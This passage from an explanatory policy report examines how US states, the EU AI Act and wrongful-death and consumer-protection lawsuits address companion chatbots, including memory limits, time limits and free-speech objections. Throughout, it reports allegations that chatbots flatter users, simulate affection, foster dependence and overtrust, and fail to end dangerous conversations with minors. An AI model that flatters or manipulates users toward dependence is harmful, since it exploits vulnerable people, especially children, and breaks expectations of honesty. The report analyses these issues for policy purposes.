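The evidence for individual rules is uneven. Memory had no detectable effect on most outcomes in Kirk's month-long trial, but California's lawmakers had another reason for limiting memory: safeguards can weaken as a chatbot builds on earlier conversations. The time limits rest on an association between heavy use and poor well-being that may not be causal. The main trials described so far studied adults, whereas these laws protect children, who may react more strongly.

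A White House executive order of December 2025 discouraged states from regulating AI but made an exception for child safety. JCOTS reports that several states focused on minors for that reason. Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026. One proposal, the SAFE BOTs Act, would fund a four-year study of chatbots and minors' mental health but would also block state laws on the same matters.

Enforcement may be weak. JCOTS points out that attorneys general have few staff to spare, that terms such as "reasonable efforts" are unclear, and that there is no technical agency to clarify them. Companies have also shaped the rules. Lawmakers changed California's 2025 law at the industry's request, and many advocacy groups then withdrew their support.

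### European rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 protects adults as well as children. It bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Like the American laws, it requires companies to tell users they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

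The ban could cover an AI companion that pressures a lonely user into serious debt, but a reply that keeps someone talking for another minute would hardly count as significant harm, even if a company sent such replies millions of times a day. Regulators would have to show that these small pressures add up to a large harm, and trials so far have not settled whether they do.

### Lawsuits over design

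In a defective-design case, the plaintiff argues that a product's design made it unreasonably dangerous, and often that the maker could have chosen a safer one. In a chatbot, the alleged defect might be its tendency to agree with users, its simulated affection or its failure to end a dangerous conversation. Plaintiffs can then challenge the chatbot's design as well as particular sentences it produced, which the company could defend as speech.

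OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits by November 2025, according to JCOTS. States have mostly relied on consumer-protection law, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. Kentucky's January 2026 complaint comes closest to the argument about engagement, alleging that Character.AI used deceptive and addictive design to hook minors.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. The state alleges that they promoted ChatGPT in a way that leads ordinary consumers to credit it with clinical expertise and accuracy. In effect, it accuses the company of encouraging overtrust. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT harmed children and deceived adults, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The companies dispute the central allegations.

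In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's suit against Character.AI go ahead, including claims about the app's design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. By early 2026 Character.AI and Google had settled several suits over minors' use of chatbots, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*. Settlements can compensate families, but they don't establish whether a design was defective, so that question remains open.

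Companies have used two main defences. Character.AI argued that the Constitution protects what its chatbots produce. OpenAI responded to the Raine family's lawsuit by arguing that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and that the chatbot had urged him many times to seek help.

Plaintiffs normally have to show that the design more likely than not caused the harm, which is difficult. Averages from research trials seldom show this for one person. In Kirk's trial, warmth added about four percentage points to the share of people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. If that share was 25% with a warm model and 21% with a colder one, warmth would have made the difference for only four in every 25 of the warm model's users who felt this way. Families therefore have to rely on the record of the user's conversations, which can reveal far more about one person than any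 research trial. States have an easier task because they can base a consumer-protection case on what a company did and claimed, without proving that it caused a particular death.

Lawsuits can have an effect before any verdict. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects Florida's suit to give other plaintiffs a model and show lawmakers which chatbot behaviours they might ban, whether or not the state wins. Courts can also order companies to hand over internal records, which could show whether staff knew that a feature caused dependence. Outside researchers can rarely find this out.

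### Objections to regulation

Free speech is the main legal objection to these laws in the United States. Lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot's output counts as speech, and the Constitution may also protect a user's right to receive that output. Rules about session length and notifications are probably easier to defend than rules about what a chatbot may express. New York's law is open to a free speech challenge because the bill, according to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, also banned output framed as the AI's personal opinion.

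Vague wording adds to the problem. Gluck, who analyses AI policy at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that New York's law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, an AI tutor that congratulates a child for solving a hard sum could count as flattering her. California tries to avoid this by banning only praise that is disproportionate to the context, which leaves companies and courts to decide what is proportionate.

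Adults can object that the state should not choose their chatbot's personality, especially as many of them prefer an agreeable one. As a compromise, JCOTS suggests starting every user with a model that limits flattery and emotional language, and letting adults turn on a warmer one. It also recommends usage summaries and an easy exit for everyone. Letting adults choose respects their preferences better than a ban. But in Kirk's trial, much of the appeal of warmth faded within a month, so the choice someone makes on the first evening is a poor guide to what they will be glad to have later.

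Laws and lawsuits could lead companies to withhold emotional support that lonely people value. JCOTS cites a Pew survey in which 14% of American adults used chatbots for companionship or emotional support, and some of the people Vecchione interviewed couldn't afford a therapist. California's law lets a chatbot comfort a child but not encourage her to rely on it for emotional support. A company worried about lawsuits may end both kinds of conversation rather than try to tell them apart. Connecticut's law gives companies even more reason to be cautious, because it applies to what a chatbot is foreseeably capable of doing, and almost any language model can do a great deal. The easiest way to comply may be to exclude minors altogether.

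In Kirk's trial, four weeks with warmer models brought no detectable benefit to psychosocial health, which suggests that this loss could be smaller than people fear. But that result is an average for British adults who signed up for a study, so it is weak evidence about a teenager with nobody else to talk to.

Lawmakers also struggle to define which products to cover. Oregon's definition covers a system designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeping up a personal dialogue. A general assistant that never asked such questions might fall outside it, even if people confided in it every night. California's and Washington's definitions depend on what a chatbot can do, and Gluck thinks they could cover tutors and general assistants. IAPP's *A view from DC* warns that Washington's law could also unintentionally cover a company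 that uses a chatbot to build brand loyalty. The Business Council of New York State complained in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft of New York's bill would have covered coding assistants and customer service.

JCOTS concludes that separating companions from other chatbots makes little sense for policy, because the risks come from technology and design features that both share. It would have the law cover all chatbots except those whose makers demonstrate adequate safeguards or build in limits, such as preventing a conversation from continuing past three hours or resuming from memory. That would cover general assistants, which rules limited to companions leave out, but it would also create paperwork for many harmless products.

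These laws mostly don't address lost skill. California exempts chatbots that an employer provides only to its staff, and several states exempt tools used only for productivity. The bookkeeper is an adult who uses a general assistant, mostly for work. She already knows the assistant is not human, but if she lived in Washington and the law covered her chatbot, she would get a notice saying so every three hours.
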